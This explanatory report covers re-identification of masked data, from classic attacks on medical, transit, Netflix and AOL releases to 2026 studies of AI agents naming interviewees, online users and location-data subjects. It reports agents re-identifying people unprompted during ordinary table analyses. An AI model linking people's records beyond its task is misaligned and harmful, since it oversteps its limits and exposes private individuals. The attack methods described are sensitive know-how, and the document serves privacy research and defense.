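The rate varies between datasets. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out about 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, China.

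Critics suggested that people would be much harder to distinguish in a larger file, and El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a file of some 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this with data on a million people. Three points singled out 98% of people among 100,000 and 93% among the full million. The study's model predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a file of 60 million, with a calculated lower bound of 22%.

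They also tested El Emam's method, which assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person. Using two points and starting from 200,000 people, it predicted that 30% would be unique among a million, but the measured share was about 70%. The range from 22% to 93% leaves a lot of uncertainty, but even the lower bound is far above 1%.

### Forecasting from a small test

A custodian who tests an attack on a small file needs to know how well it would work on a large one. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fit a curve to an attack's success rate at several file sizes and extend it to larger ones. If an attack correctly identifies 99% of people in a file of 100 and 80% in a file of 1,000, the curve predicts about 21% in a file of 10,000.

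The curve has two parameters. One is entropy, the average amount of identifying information, and the other describes how much of the population has rare combinations. With 40 bits of entropy, the law's forecast for the world's population ranges from 45% to 99%, depending on the second parameter. A popular rule of thumb uses entropy alone and says 33 bits can identify anyone on Earth, because 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about 8.6 billion people. This requires every combination to be equally common.

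The researchers checked the law against 476 measured curves. When they forecast results for ten times as many people, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching on fixed columns and about 10 points for machine-learning methods that match faces, writing or movements. For a hundred times as many people, the errors grew to about 12 and 18 points. A trial on 1,000 rows is therefore a reasonable guide to 10,000 rows but a poor one to a million. A low forecast doesn't make a file safe, because an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time on average may still be able to identify some people with near certainty.

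### From a unique row to a named person

An attacker who finds a unique row still has to match it to a name. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2012), in *A Critical Re-examination of Health Data Identification Risks and Privacy Protections*, raised this objection to Sweeney's use of a voter list to find a state governor's hospital record. The list contained 54,805 of the roughly 99,000 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Barth-Jones estimated that about 45,000 adults there were unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code, but about 35% of adults weren't on the list. This left about 29,000 people, or 29% of the city, whom an attacker might name if they were also in the hospital file.

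Gaps in the list can also produce false matches. The governor was the only man on it with his birth date and ZIP code, but an unregistered man might have shared them. The 2000 census counted 174 men of the governor's age in that ZIP code. That is an average of 0.48 men for each of 365 birthdays, so the chance that no other man there shared his birth date was e<sup>−0.48</sup>, or 62%.

The 2019 model gives a similar figure of 58%. Its estimate for the chance of a correct match is higher, at 77%, because an attacker choosing between two men would still be right half the time. Adding the governor's number of children raises that chance to 99.8%. The objection is therefore much weaker when a file has many columns.

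It is also weaker when the file covers everyone, because an attacker can see from the file itself that only one row fits. For some rows, an attacker hardly needs a register. *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information* gives the example of a record whose city is Ottawa and whose profession is mayor.

For other rows, a custodian can multiply the estimate by the share of people who meet each further condition. Suppose an outsider has a 10% extract of the million-person dataset with all five columns. The last two shares below are invented, and a real custodian would have to measure them.

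| Condition | Share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The person is in the extract | 10% | 100,000 |
| The person is unique in the population | 78% | 78,000 |
| The attacker can find all five details | 40% | 31,000 |
| Those details match the official record | 80% | 25,000 |

The attacker could name about a quarter of the people in the extract, rather than 78%. The last condition matters because people change jobs and agencies classify the same job differently. If the attacker can't find someone's family size, the custodian should use the four-column figure of 29% for that person instead of 78%.

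Some of the attacker's matches may also be wrong. If her outside sources cover 40% of the population, each cell contains an average of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 people she doesn't know about. The chance that no such person shares her target's cell is e<sup>−0.15</sup>, or 86%. In the other 14% of cases, the row she finds may belong to someone else.

Multiplying the shares assumes the conditions are independent, but they probably aren't. For example, a vet has a rarer job than a shop worker and is also more likely to appear on an employer's website. The number of people at risk could therefore be higher than 25,000.

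The right adjustment also depends on the attacker. A former partner may already know all five details and that the target was in the hospital file. If so, he can pick out the target's record when no one else in the file shares those details, so the custodian shouldn't lower the risk estimate as it would for an outsider.

Attacks on location data have re-identified far fewer people than are unique in the data. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a comparison of seven matching algorithms in which the best re-identified about 20% of people. But an AI agent that searches the web for every row could increase the share of people whose details an attacker can find.

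## What re-identification attacks found before AI agents

For about two decades before AI agents, researchers and journalists identified people in records that custodians had released as anonymous. Their success rates ranged from 90% of the people in one small file to one person among about 657,000. The rates varied mostly because of how the custodian masked the data, what the attackers already knew, and whether researchers calculated the rate as a share of the people they looked for or of all records in the file.

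### A governor's hospital record

In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney recalls learning in 1997 that Massachusetts was about to widely share medical data on state employees. The state commission that buys their health insurance had removed names and addresses from the records of about 135,000 employees and relatives. According to Sweeney, the data still had nearly a hundred columns for each visit, including ZIP code, full birth date and sex.

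Latanya Sweeney identified Massachusetts Governor William Weld's record in a medical file on state employees that had names removed. She paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived. He was the only man on the list with his birth date and ZIP code, and only one person in the medical file had the same sex, birth date and ZIP code.

The voter list left out almost half the city, so it couldn't prove that the record was the governor's, but news reports could. He had collapsed at a public ceremony in 1996, and newspapers had reported his hospital, tests, diagnosis and discharge date. Barth-Jones argues that these facts were enough to find and confirm the record without the voter list. He is probably right, but that makes the attack easier against anyone whose illness is reported in the news. We can learn little from the case about the risk to the other people in the file, because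 Sweeney was looking for only one man.

### Thirty years of Australian medical bills

In August 2016 Australia's health department published medical and pharmaceutical bills from 1984 to 2014 for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. It had encrypted the ID numbers of patients and suppliers such as doctors, removed some rare events, and shifted every date by up to two weeks. The data still included each patient's birth year, sex and state, and a code for each service or prescription.

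Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague first broke the encryption of the supplier numbers. The department's description of its method suggested an insecure use of random-number generation, and they guessed the details and reversed the encryption (*Health Data in an Open World*, 2017). They told the department in September 2016, and it took the file offline.

They then looked for patients without decrypting anything. They used Wikipedia and news stories to find footballers' injuries, politicians' operations and the birth dates of well-known women's children. They turned these into 43 queries, and seven each matched exactly one record.

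To check the matches, the researchers used government counts for the whole population of how often doctors billed for each service, by month, state and ten-year age group. For one operation, the counts included two other patients who might have been the person in the file, so the chance of a mistake was at most two in three. The researchers concluded that three or four of the seven matches were probably right. This fits the sample size, since a file that covers a tenth of the population should include about four of 43 people.

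Another search, which produced a false match, shows why such checks matter. A politician had been diagnosed with tuberculosis, which is rare in Australia, and the file recorded a test for a man of the right age. The researchers were fairly confident of the match until they saw that four men in his state and age group had been tested at about that time.

Shifting the dates gave little protection. More than 55,000 women in the file had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. Shifting dates by up to 90 days would have ruined many studies of pregnancy and still left over 9,000 women unique.

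### Hospital stays matched to news stories

Washington State sold a file of nearly every hospital stay in the state for $50. The 2011 file covered 648,384 stays. It listed each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and length of stay, but no names or street addresses.

In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) searched a newspaper archive for reports of people in the hospital, mostly after road accidents. She found 81 people treated in Washington, looked up their birth dates and ZIP codes in an online public-records service, and then used software to search the hospital file for matching stays.

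The software matched 35 people (43%) to exactly one record. Another 21 people matched two or more records, and 25 matched none. A reporter chose 15 of the 35 to phone and reached eight, who all confirmed that the record was theirs. If only 25 of the 35 matches were correct, eight chosen at random would all be correct about one time in 20. The calls are good evidence that most of the matches were correct, but not that all were. Sweeney later wrote that an independent third party verified every match, but the 2013 paper reports only these eight confirmations. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* gives the verified rate as 23%, or eight of 35, which counts everyone the reporter didn't reach as unconfirmed.

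Ten of the 35 records included details that a news report of a car crash would not usually mention, such as venereal disease, drug dependency or alcohol use. Washington State responded by restricting the full file to applicants who pass a review. Other buyers now get a reduced version and must sign an agreement.

### Train and tram journeys in Victoria

In July 2018 the Australian state of Victoria gave a data competition records of three years of journeys made with 15.2 million public transport cards. Anyone with the link could download the file. The state had replaced the card numbers but kept the stops, the times to the second and the type of card. The 74 types included cards for children, federal police and members of the state parliament. The transit agency's chief information officer had approved the preparations, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

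The team that had attacked the medical bills first looked for its own members' cards. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* reports that two members could see their recent trips online because they had registered their cards. The times of two trips were enough to find each person's card.

One of the two remembered boarding a tram with a colleague after a seminar. Four other cards had touched on at the same stop within five seconds of his own card. Two were concession cards and one had hardly any trips, so the fourth was probably the colleague's. Its record showed regular trips to a station near the colleague's home, and the colleague confirmed the date it had expired.

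The researchers then used tweets to identify a politician they did not know. Only two parliamentary cards had ever been used at the station beside his office, and only one of them was used there regularly. Eighteen of his tweets about train travel matched journeys on that card. Three of those tweets would have been enough to identify his card even if it had been an ordinary one.

The study shows how little an acquaintance needs to know to identify someone. A former partner who remembers one shared journey might be able to work out where the person lives and when they travel. The researchers identified only four people, all with their consent, so the study doesn't show how many cardholders an attacker could identify.

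### Netflix and AOL

Data releases by two companies became as well known as any government's, and AI agents have since repeated attacks on both. In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed customers' details but kept the ratings and their dates.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes software that scores every record against what an attacker knows about a target. The software weights each film by 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts twice as much as one with 10,000. It reports a match only if the best score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores vary).

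The researchers simulated an attacker's knowledge by taking ratings and dates from the file itself and adding errors. Eight ratings singled out 99% of subscribers, even when two were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68%.

The real attack was much smaller. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the file with public ratings by a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and matched two of them. The best-matching records for these two users scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best, so a coincidence is very unlikely, but nobody confirmed the identities. They call the result a proof of concept.

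AOL released search logs for about 657,000 users in 2006. It replaced user names with numbers but didn't change the searches. *New York Times* reporters identified one woman, who confirmed they were right. Her searches had included her town and her own name, according to *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011).

### Records masked to a standard

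The 2011 review found 14 published attacks that had re-identified real people. In the 11 where the total number of records was known, attackers re-identified an average of 26% of records. For health data alone, the average was 34%. Both averages are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 5% to 48% and 0% to 74%.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular file because they combine very different attacks. In one, Sweeney identified 18 of 20 patients in a cancer registry. In another, she looked for one person among 135,000 in the Massachusetts data. The highest rates came from small files.

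Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that the custodian had masked to a recognized standard. The review used the two standards in HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. One of them, Safe Harbor, requires the custodian to remove 18 kinds of identifier, give dates only as years, and cut ZIP codes to their first three digits (or replace them with zeros where those three digits cover 20,000 people or fewer). The custodian must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone (Rijo 2026, *Explaining de-identification*). The other standard requires a statistical expert to document that the risk of re-identification is very small.

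One of the two attacks compared a sample of UK census records with a household survey and produced eight confirmed matches. Barth-Jones describes the other in detail, a test for the US health department. A team of statisticians took about 15,000 admission records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system, de-identified to the Safe Harbor standard, and compared them with a commercial marketing file. They found 20 suspected matches. The hospital system checked these against the real names and confirmed two.

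That is 0.013% of the records. Of the attackers' named matches, 10% were correct. Even under very cautious assumptions about what an attacker might know, the team estimated the risk at below 0.22%.

The Washington State attack also had a low match rate per record, about 0.005% (35 of 648,384 stays). But Sweeney was looking for only 81 people, so her recall, the share of target records that an attacker names correctly, was as high as 43%. The rate per record is a reasonable guide to an average patient's risk, but recall is more relevant to someone whose accident was in the newspaper.

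### The dispute over masking

The law professor Paul Ohm argued in 2010 that computer scientists could re-identify people with "astonishing ease". According to Sweeney's summary, Ohm believes nobody can make useful data anonymous in a society with so much other data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov explain that methods such as k-anonymity require the custodian to decide in advance which columns an attacker could know. When a record contains hundreds of small facts, an attacker might know any of them, and might know different ones about each person. One film rating identifies almost nobody, but eight together are usually enough to identify someone. Once a record is linked to a name, everything in it can help identify the same person in other data. Culnane and colleagues add that an attacker can return to a published file decades later with new information.

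El Emam and colleagues reply that the published attacks can't show that masking fails, because most of them targeted data that nobody had masked to a standard. They advise custodians to keep masking data and to add contracts that forbid re-identification. Barth-Jones argues that population registers generally have gaps like those in the Cambridge voter list, which leave attackers unsure of their matches. He puts the risk from voter lists under Safe Harbor at about one in 3,500 and compares it to the risk from lightning. He also cites the law professor Jane Yakowitz on what society would lose if exaggerated fears stopped data sharing. According to Sweeney, Yakowitz considers past claims of re-identification overstated.

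Poor masking explains the Massachusetts, AOL and Victorian cases, and the Washington State file was more detailed than Safe Harbor allows. The Australian medical bills are harder to explain this way, because the department took several steps to protect patients. Its file would also have failed Safe Harbor, since it gave dates more precise than the year, but so would most linked datasets detailed enough to show how long patients wait for treatment. Sweeney reports that only three of the 33 US states that shared hospital data met the standard, and the law didn't require states to meet it. The low re-identification rate in the health department's test therefore doesn't apply to much of the data that governments use or release.

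That test also tried only one kind of attack. Sweeney objects that it matched people on basic demographic details after Safe Harbor had already removed most of that information. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tried matching on other details, using data from a study of household pollution in California that was masked at least as heavily as Safe Harbor requires. One team tried to name the participants, while another held their real identities. By comparing details of the homes with a $35 property-tax file, the first team correctly named eight of 32 people in one neighborhood. When the data gave birth years only in ranges of 10 or 20 years, they correctly named one.

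The test was small, and the attackers knew which neighborhoods the study had covered, so they had far fewer candidates than they would in a regional hospital file. Still, it supports Narayanan and Shmatikov's point that columns nobody thinks of as identifying can help identify people, and a linked dataset would have many such columns.

The total amount of outside data only grows, but this isn't true of every source. Washington State has restricted its file, and some US states' voter lists lack the details an attacker would need. More data also doesn't guarantee correct matches, as the Australian searches showed. But Barth-Jones may put too much weight on uncertainty as a protection. Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues note that a convincing but wrong match can harm a person as much as a correct one.

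Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* quotes Deven McGraw, then a US health department official, as saying that the standards were never meant to eliminate the risk. The two sides mostly address different questions. Ohm argues that masking cannot guarantee anonymity, and the evidence supports him. El Emam and Barth-Jones argue that masking greatly reduces the number of people an ordinary attacker can name, which is also true.

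### Attacks that nobody published

Both sides rely on published attacks, which are an unrepresentative sample. Researchers have little reason to attack a well-masked file, and a failed attack makes a less interesting paper, so the average published success rate would be too high. But a lender who secretly identifies cancer patients won't publish the result, and an embarrassed custodian may hide a successful test, which would make the average too low.

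El Emam and colleagues calculated how many unpublished attacks it would take to change their average success rate of 26%. If 23 attacks with a 10% success rate had gone unpublished, the true average would probably be below 26%. It would take 65 unpublished attacks with a 30% success rate to push it clearly above 26%. They consider that many unpublished attacks plausible, so the average could be wrong in either direction.

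There is direct evidence that people suppressed findings from successful attacks. After Sweeney identified the patients in the cancer registry, a court sealed her method. More than 20 academic publications rejected her Massachusetts work and related analyses. She reports that computer science journals wanted a technical solution as well as an attack, while health policy journals feared that such papers would discourage data sharing. In 2016 the Australian government proposed making it a crime to re-identify people in data it had published as de-identified. Culnane and colleagues warned that this would deter research. Failed attacks leave less evidence, so these examples don't prove that more successful attacks than failed ones went unpublished.

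Both sides also have a stake in the dispute. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) discloses that El Emam founded a company, Privacy Analytics, and that all four authors do paid consulting on de-identification. Sweeney's criticism of the review also contains an error. She writes that the review dismissed 11 attacks because they weren't verifiable re-identifications, but it counts 11 of the 14 as verified.

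### Labor, cost and outside data

Barth-Jones wrote in 2012 that re-identifying Safe Harbor data took serious computing and mathematical skill. For less protected files, patience and judgment mattered more. Sweeney gave a temporary worker five Washington State cases that her software had failed to match on all the details. The worker had no training in computing, statistics or medicine, but solved all five in two days using free online sources. In one case, the hospital had recorded the ZIP code of a soccer player's team instead of his home ZIP code. At five cases every two days, one person would need about a year and a half to work through a thousand patients.

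The files were cheap, but the cost of identifying each person varied. Public-records services charged $3 to $10 for a single search, or as little as $40 a year for unlimited searches. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin's *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* estimated that an attack using voter lists would cost between $0 and $17,000 per person identified, depending on the state.

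Attackers' accuracy depended heavily on outside data. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* lists tests on two UK government surveys alongside the US hospital test.

| Masked data | What the attackers had | Suspected matches that were right |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital records (Safe Harbor) | Marketing file | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey | Information from the web | 6 of 50 (12%) |
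| UK Labour Force Survey | Commercial data | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| UK Living Costs and Food Survey | Less precise geography in the survey | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| UK Living Costs and Food Survey | More precise geography in the survey | 18 of 42 (43%) |

Some organizations already had better data than these attackers. Culnane and colleagues calculated that nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million Australian patients with bills in 2014 had a unique total of government medical benefits for that year. A private health insurer that knew its customers' claims could have matched many of them to their records by adding up the payments.

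For everyone else, useful facts were scattered across news stories, property records and social media, and somebody had to find and interpret them for each target. An AI agent can do this work for many targets at once, though it can't find facts that nobody recorded. The custodian can also keep outside data away from the masked records. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that the academic literature describes no further re-identification methods where a custodian strictly controls access and prevents users from linking other data. An analyst's agent that can read the records and search the web would remove that protection.

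## What AI agents have re-identified

In 2026 several research teams gave masked records to AI agents and counted how many people the agents could name. The share ranged from about 3% in one set of interviews to 67% in a set of online accounts, and the reported costs were at most about $4 per attempt. Most of the records were interviews or online posts rather than rows in a table, and several teams chose people who already had a large online presence.

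### Interviews with real people

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which scientists, creative professionals and other workers told an AI interviewer how they used AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Four teams then tried to identify the interviewees.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) started with the 125 scientists. A language model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. The agent gave its highest rating to matches for seven interviews, and Li accepted six of these matches after comparing the interviews with the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

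Most publications have several authors, so matching an interview to a publication may only narrow the possible interviewees to a few people. Some of Li's matches were theses, which have a single author, so those matches identify the interviewee. In the seventh case, the interviewee's paper was probably still under review, but the agent found earlier papers by largely the same group. That interview may become identifiable once the paper is published.

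Other teams found similar numbers. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) ran an agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) confirmed the identities of six scientists. Wen and Li (*AGENTDOXX*, 2026) tried all 1,250 interviews and counted 43 matches (3.4%), accepting a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs.

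Li's six matches are only about 5% of the 125 scientists, a share much closer to 3.4% than Li's success rate of 25%. No team could check its matches against a list of true names. Requiring repeated runs to agree removes lucky guesses, but an agent that makes the same mistake every time would still pass.

These interviews were also lightly protected. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

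### Interviews with known answers

To measure success properly, Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 artificial interviews about real people. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write an interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers then removed all personal names and checked the text for other direct identifiers. When 30 people tried to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

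The researchers tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning level and access to web search. Agents with web access could make up to ten searches, and the software hid any results from the original forum. The five best combinations each suggested the right name for 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of them used open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Providers can refuse such requests or ban users when they host the model, but not when people run it themselves.

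Turning off web search reduced the success rate, but three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people, using what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, named 2.8%. Even with web access, the agents often began with a guess. In about 22% of the interviews, Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models, searched for the right name before any result had shown it.

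Blocking web access is therefore a useful but incomplete protection. A model might still identify a politician or a well-known surgeon in a masked record from its training alone, but it is much less likely to identify the only vet in Northmoor that way.

Agents often suggested several people for one interview, so many suggestions were wrong. For the six strongest set-ups, only 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct. But the agents rated their confidence, and when the researchers kept only names rated high or very high, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker who filters this way loses some correct matches. With web search, Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for about 39% of interviews, compared with 12% without it.

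This result weakens an older argument for masking, made by Barth-Jones, that gaps in public registers leave attackers unsure which of their matches are right. An agent's confidence ratings can help an attacker separate right matches from wrong ones, but not with every model. Without web search, only 55% of the names that DeepSeek-V4 Flash rated "very high" were correct. An attacker would have to test the agent on people she already knew before trusting its ratings.

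Success also depended on the person's occupation. When only confident answers are counted, the set-ups correctly named an average of 51% of professors but 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, research area and publications together point to one person, whereas many actors share film credits. Public registers might expose doctors and company directors in a government dataset in the same way.

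The 47% to 48% figure is probably too high for the general population. Everyone in the set had chosen to publish details about themselves, and the interviews drew on those details. The scoring also accepted names with similar spellings, so it may have counted a few wrong names as correct.

### Online accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion website, whose real names they knew from the users' linked LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed direct identifiers, then an agent with web search tried to name the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

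The same approach worked less well on Reddit. The agent correctly named 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life, but only 9 of 36 who asked for career advice. Many in the second group wrote about software jobs in general terms and never mentioned an employer or project.

The study's best-known result, 68% recall at 90% precision, comes from a different test, in which a fixed sequence of programs and language models compared LinkedIn profiles with a pool of Hacker News accounts, without searching the web. Recall fell from 68% with 1,000 accounts in the pool to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolated that it would be 45% with a million.

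An older matching method, adapted from the Netflix attack, found almost nobody at the same precision. The researchers had to convert the posts into a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, before using this method, so it had less information than the language models. Language models matter here mainly because they can match prose without this conversion.

The researchers matched far more people when the two sets of data had more information in common. In another test, they split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A masked tax record may have little in common with what a person writes online, but a record that links tax, health and employment gives an agent more to compare.

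In all these matching tests, every person the attacker looked for was in the pool. Many people in a government dataset have left little trace online, so an agent may often search for a match that doesn't exist. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches that have a true match. When there is a match, T is the chance that the attacker names the right person and W is the chance that she names the wrong one. F is the chance that she names somebody when there is no match.

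Suppose that when a search has a match, the attacker names the right person 50% of the time (T) and the wrong person 2% of the time (W), and that when it has no match, she still names someone 1% of the time (F). If every search has a match, 96% of the names she gives will be right. If only one in ten has a match, 82% will be right, and if only one in 100 does, 33% will be. She can raise this percentage by answering only when she is very confident, but then she finds fewer people.

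Lermen and colleagues estimate that when only one search in 10,000 has a match, their method could still find about 9% of matchable people, with 90% of the names it gives being correct. The evidence for this is weak because the method would have to give a wrong name in only about one in a million searches without a match, and they had only 5,000 test users without a match. A method that made no mistakes on 5,000 people could still have a true error rate of up to about six in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

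### Netflix and AOL again

Ko and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the Netflix attack, without writing any matching software themselves. They drew three random pools of 1,000 subscribers and took between two and eight ratings from each target's record. To imitate an attacker's imperfect knowledge, they changed about half of the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agent had to find the record that the ratings came from. It could write and run code but couldn't use the web.

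With two known ratings, an agent using GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The classical method found it 56.0% of the time when it allowed dates to differ by up to 14 days, and 60.2% when it allowed 21 days, which matches the errors the researchers added. An agent using Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between pools. With eight ratings, every method found the right record at least 97% of the time.

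GPT-5 therefore has an advantage only when the attacker knows very little. More importantly, someone without programming skills could carry out the attack by describing it in ordinary language. The agents found record numbers rather than names, and the pools they searched were tiny compared with the original file of 480,189 subscribers, where two ratings would match many more records.

In the AOL search logs, the agent had to find users' names. Ko and colleagues first removed histories in which users seemed to have searched for themselves. From the rest, they selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent, which had web access, proposed identities, and the researchers confirmed ten against public evidence.

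The researchers chose histories that looked promising, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate of the risk to an average AOL user. They also didn't contact anyone to confirm the matches. Still, the agent named these ten people without seeing any searches they had made for their own names, which would have been the most obvious clue.

Ordinary chatbot conversations were harder to re-identify. From 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, the researchers selected 30 that contained personal details and masked the direct identifiers. The agent identified one person, and the researchers could confirm the name in this case because the sessions came from a group of at most 12 possible users.

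### From home and workplace to a name

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested re-identification from location data on 43 volunteers in Switzerland, who agreed to the attack and gave their real home and work addresses. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around those addresses, with gaps, errors and invented leisure trips. They did not screen the volunteers for online presence.

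An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to infer a person's home and workplace, find out who might live there and check the candidates against public sources. It was designed to stop if the evidence became too weak. It named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 42%. On average, each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes.

The researchers, who knew the right answers, also searched the web and judged that 25 of the 43 people could be identified from public information. The agent identified 18 of those 25, or 72%. In two of the seven cases it missed, it had found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence, so a less cautious attacker would have named both people. Thees and colleagues compare their results with a 2007 study that named about 5% of 172 drivers using GPS data and an online phone directory.

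With only 43 volunteers, the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 28% to 57% if the volunteers were a random sample, but they weren't, and 32 of them had LinkedIn profiles. The agent also relied on a Swiss government register that lists the number of homes in each building, and not every country has one.

A linked government dataset would rarely contain phone locations, but it might contain a home postcode and an employer. The attack depended on placing the home in a particular building, and it worked best when only one household lived there. Replacing exact addresses with districts would prevent that step, but it wouldn't protect someone whose job is rare in the district.

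### Collecting the outside facts

The tests above went from a masked record to a name. An attacker can also start with a name, collect facts about the person, and look for a record that fits. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested the collecting step by asking agents and professional investigators intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers. The agents matched the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

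*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the costs as $16 and nearly $300. It reports that the agents also wrote longer dossiers on about 140 people, at about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average.

No agent in this study tried to re-identify a record. But re-identification depends partly on whether an attacker can find a target's details, and the dossiers included home addresses and relatives that the volunteers thought were private. A custodian's estimate of how often an attacker can find such details is probably too low if it was made before agents existed.

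### Linking that nobody asked for

An agent may also re-identify someone during ordinary work. Ko and colleagues tested this with 60 pairs of invented tables. Each table had ten records and nine columns of facts. One table in each pair held identified people and the other held anonymous records, and exactly one person appeared in both. The two tables shared five columns, two of which contained rare values.

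The researchers gave agents the same tables with three kinds of request: to do an ordinary analysis, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more; to find anyone who appeared in both tables; and to find a particular customer. The table below shows how often each model matched the right person, before and after the researchers added a privacy instruction.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
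|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a particular person | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

Without the instruction, Claude 4.5 linked the two records in about three-quarters of the ordinary tasks. None of the models refused an ordinary task, because nothing in the requests looked like an attack. They seldom refused the explicit requests either. The main exception was GPT-5, which refused a quarter of the requests to find a particular person from locations and times.

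The study's design probably encouraged linking. The researchers kept only tasks that needed both tables, and comparing individual rows is a natural way to combine two tables. Each table had only ten rows, so the shared person was also easy to find. But GPT-5 completed 87% of the ordinary tasks while linking someone in only 13%, so linking wasn't necessary to produce an answer. The researchers measured whether the agents finished a task, not the quality of the work, so GPT-5's answers may have been less thorough.

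This experiment most resembles, among those from 2026, an authorized agent working behind government access controls. The agent had permission to read both tables, and the user had an ordinary purpose. The risk arose because named and masked records were available in the same session. A custodian can avoid that by keeping named records out of any workspace where an agent analyzes masked ones.

### Masking text against an agent

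Wen and Li also tested whether stronger masking would stop the agents. They selected 143 of the AgentDoxx interviews that at least one agent had solved, changed them in several ways, and ran 12 set-ups on each version. The interviews already had no personal names, so the agents were using other details.

| Protection | Text changed | Average success | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
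| Standard masking of names, places and organizations | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Standard masking, then rewording | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Rewording of risky passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Removal of risky passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details in place of true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Privacy instruction only | 0% | 21.6% | 58.0% |

After standard masking with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for fixed types of identifier, at least one agent still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of the interviews, according to Wen and Li. Kimi K3 alone had the same success rate, so either the other agents identified nobody that it missed, or the combined figure should be higher.

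Standard masking did little to prevent re-identification because most of the identifying facts, such as a job, a project and a number of years, were in ordinary phrases. Rewording those phrases preserves the facts.

Removing the facts worked better. Wen and Li trained a small language model to find risky passages, using records of earlier agents' searches and findings. Deleting those passages cut the average success rate by more than half. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a similar approach called AURA, which finds and rewrites details that could help an agent's web search.

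False details were about as effective as deletion, but at least one agent still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. Some agents noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and dismissed them as transcription errors. The method also benefited from the researchers' list of true facts about each person, which they could look for in the text. A custodian seldom has such a list. Analysts would also reach wrong conclusions if a custodian changed people's jobs or illnesses without telling them.

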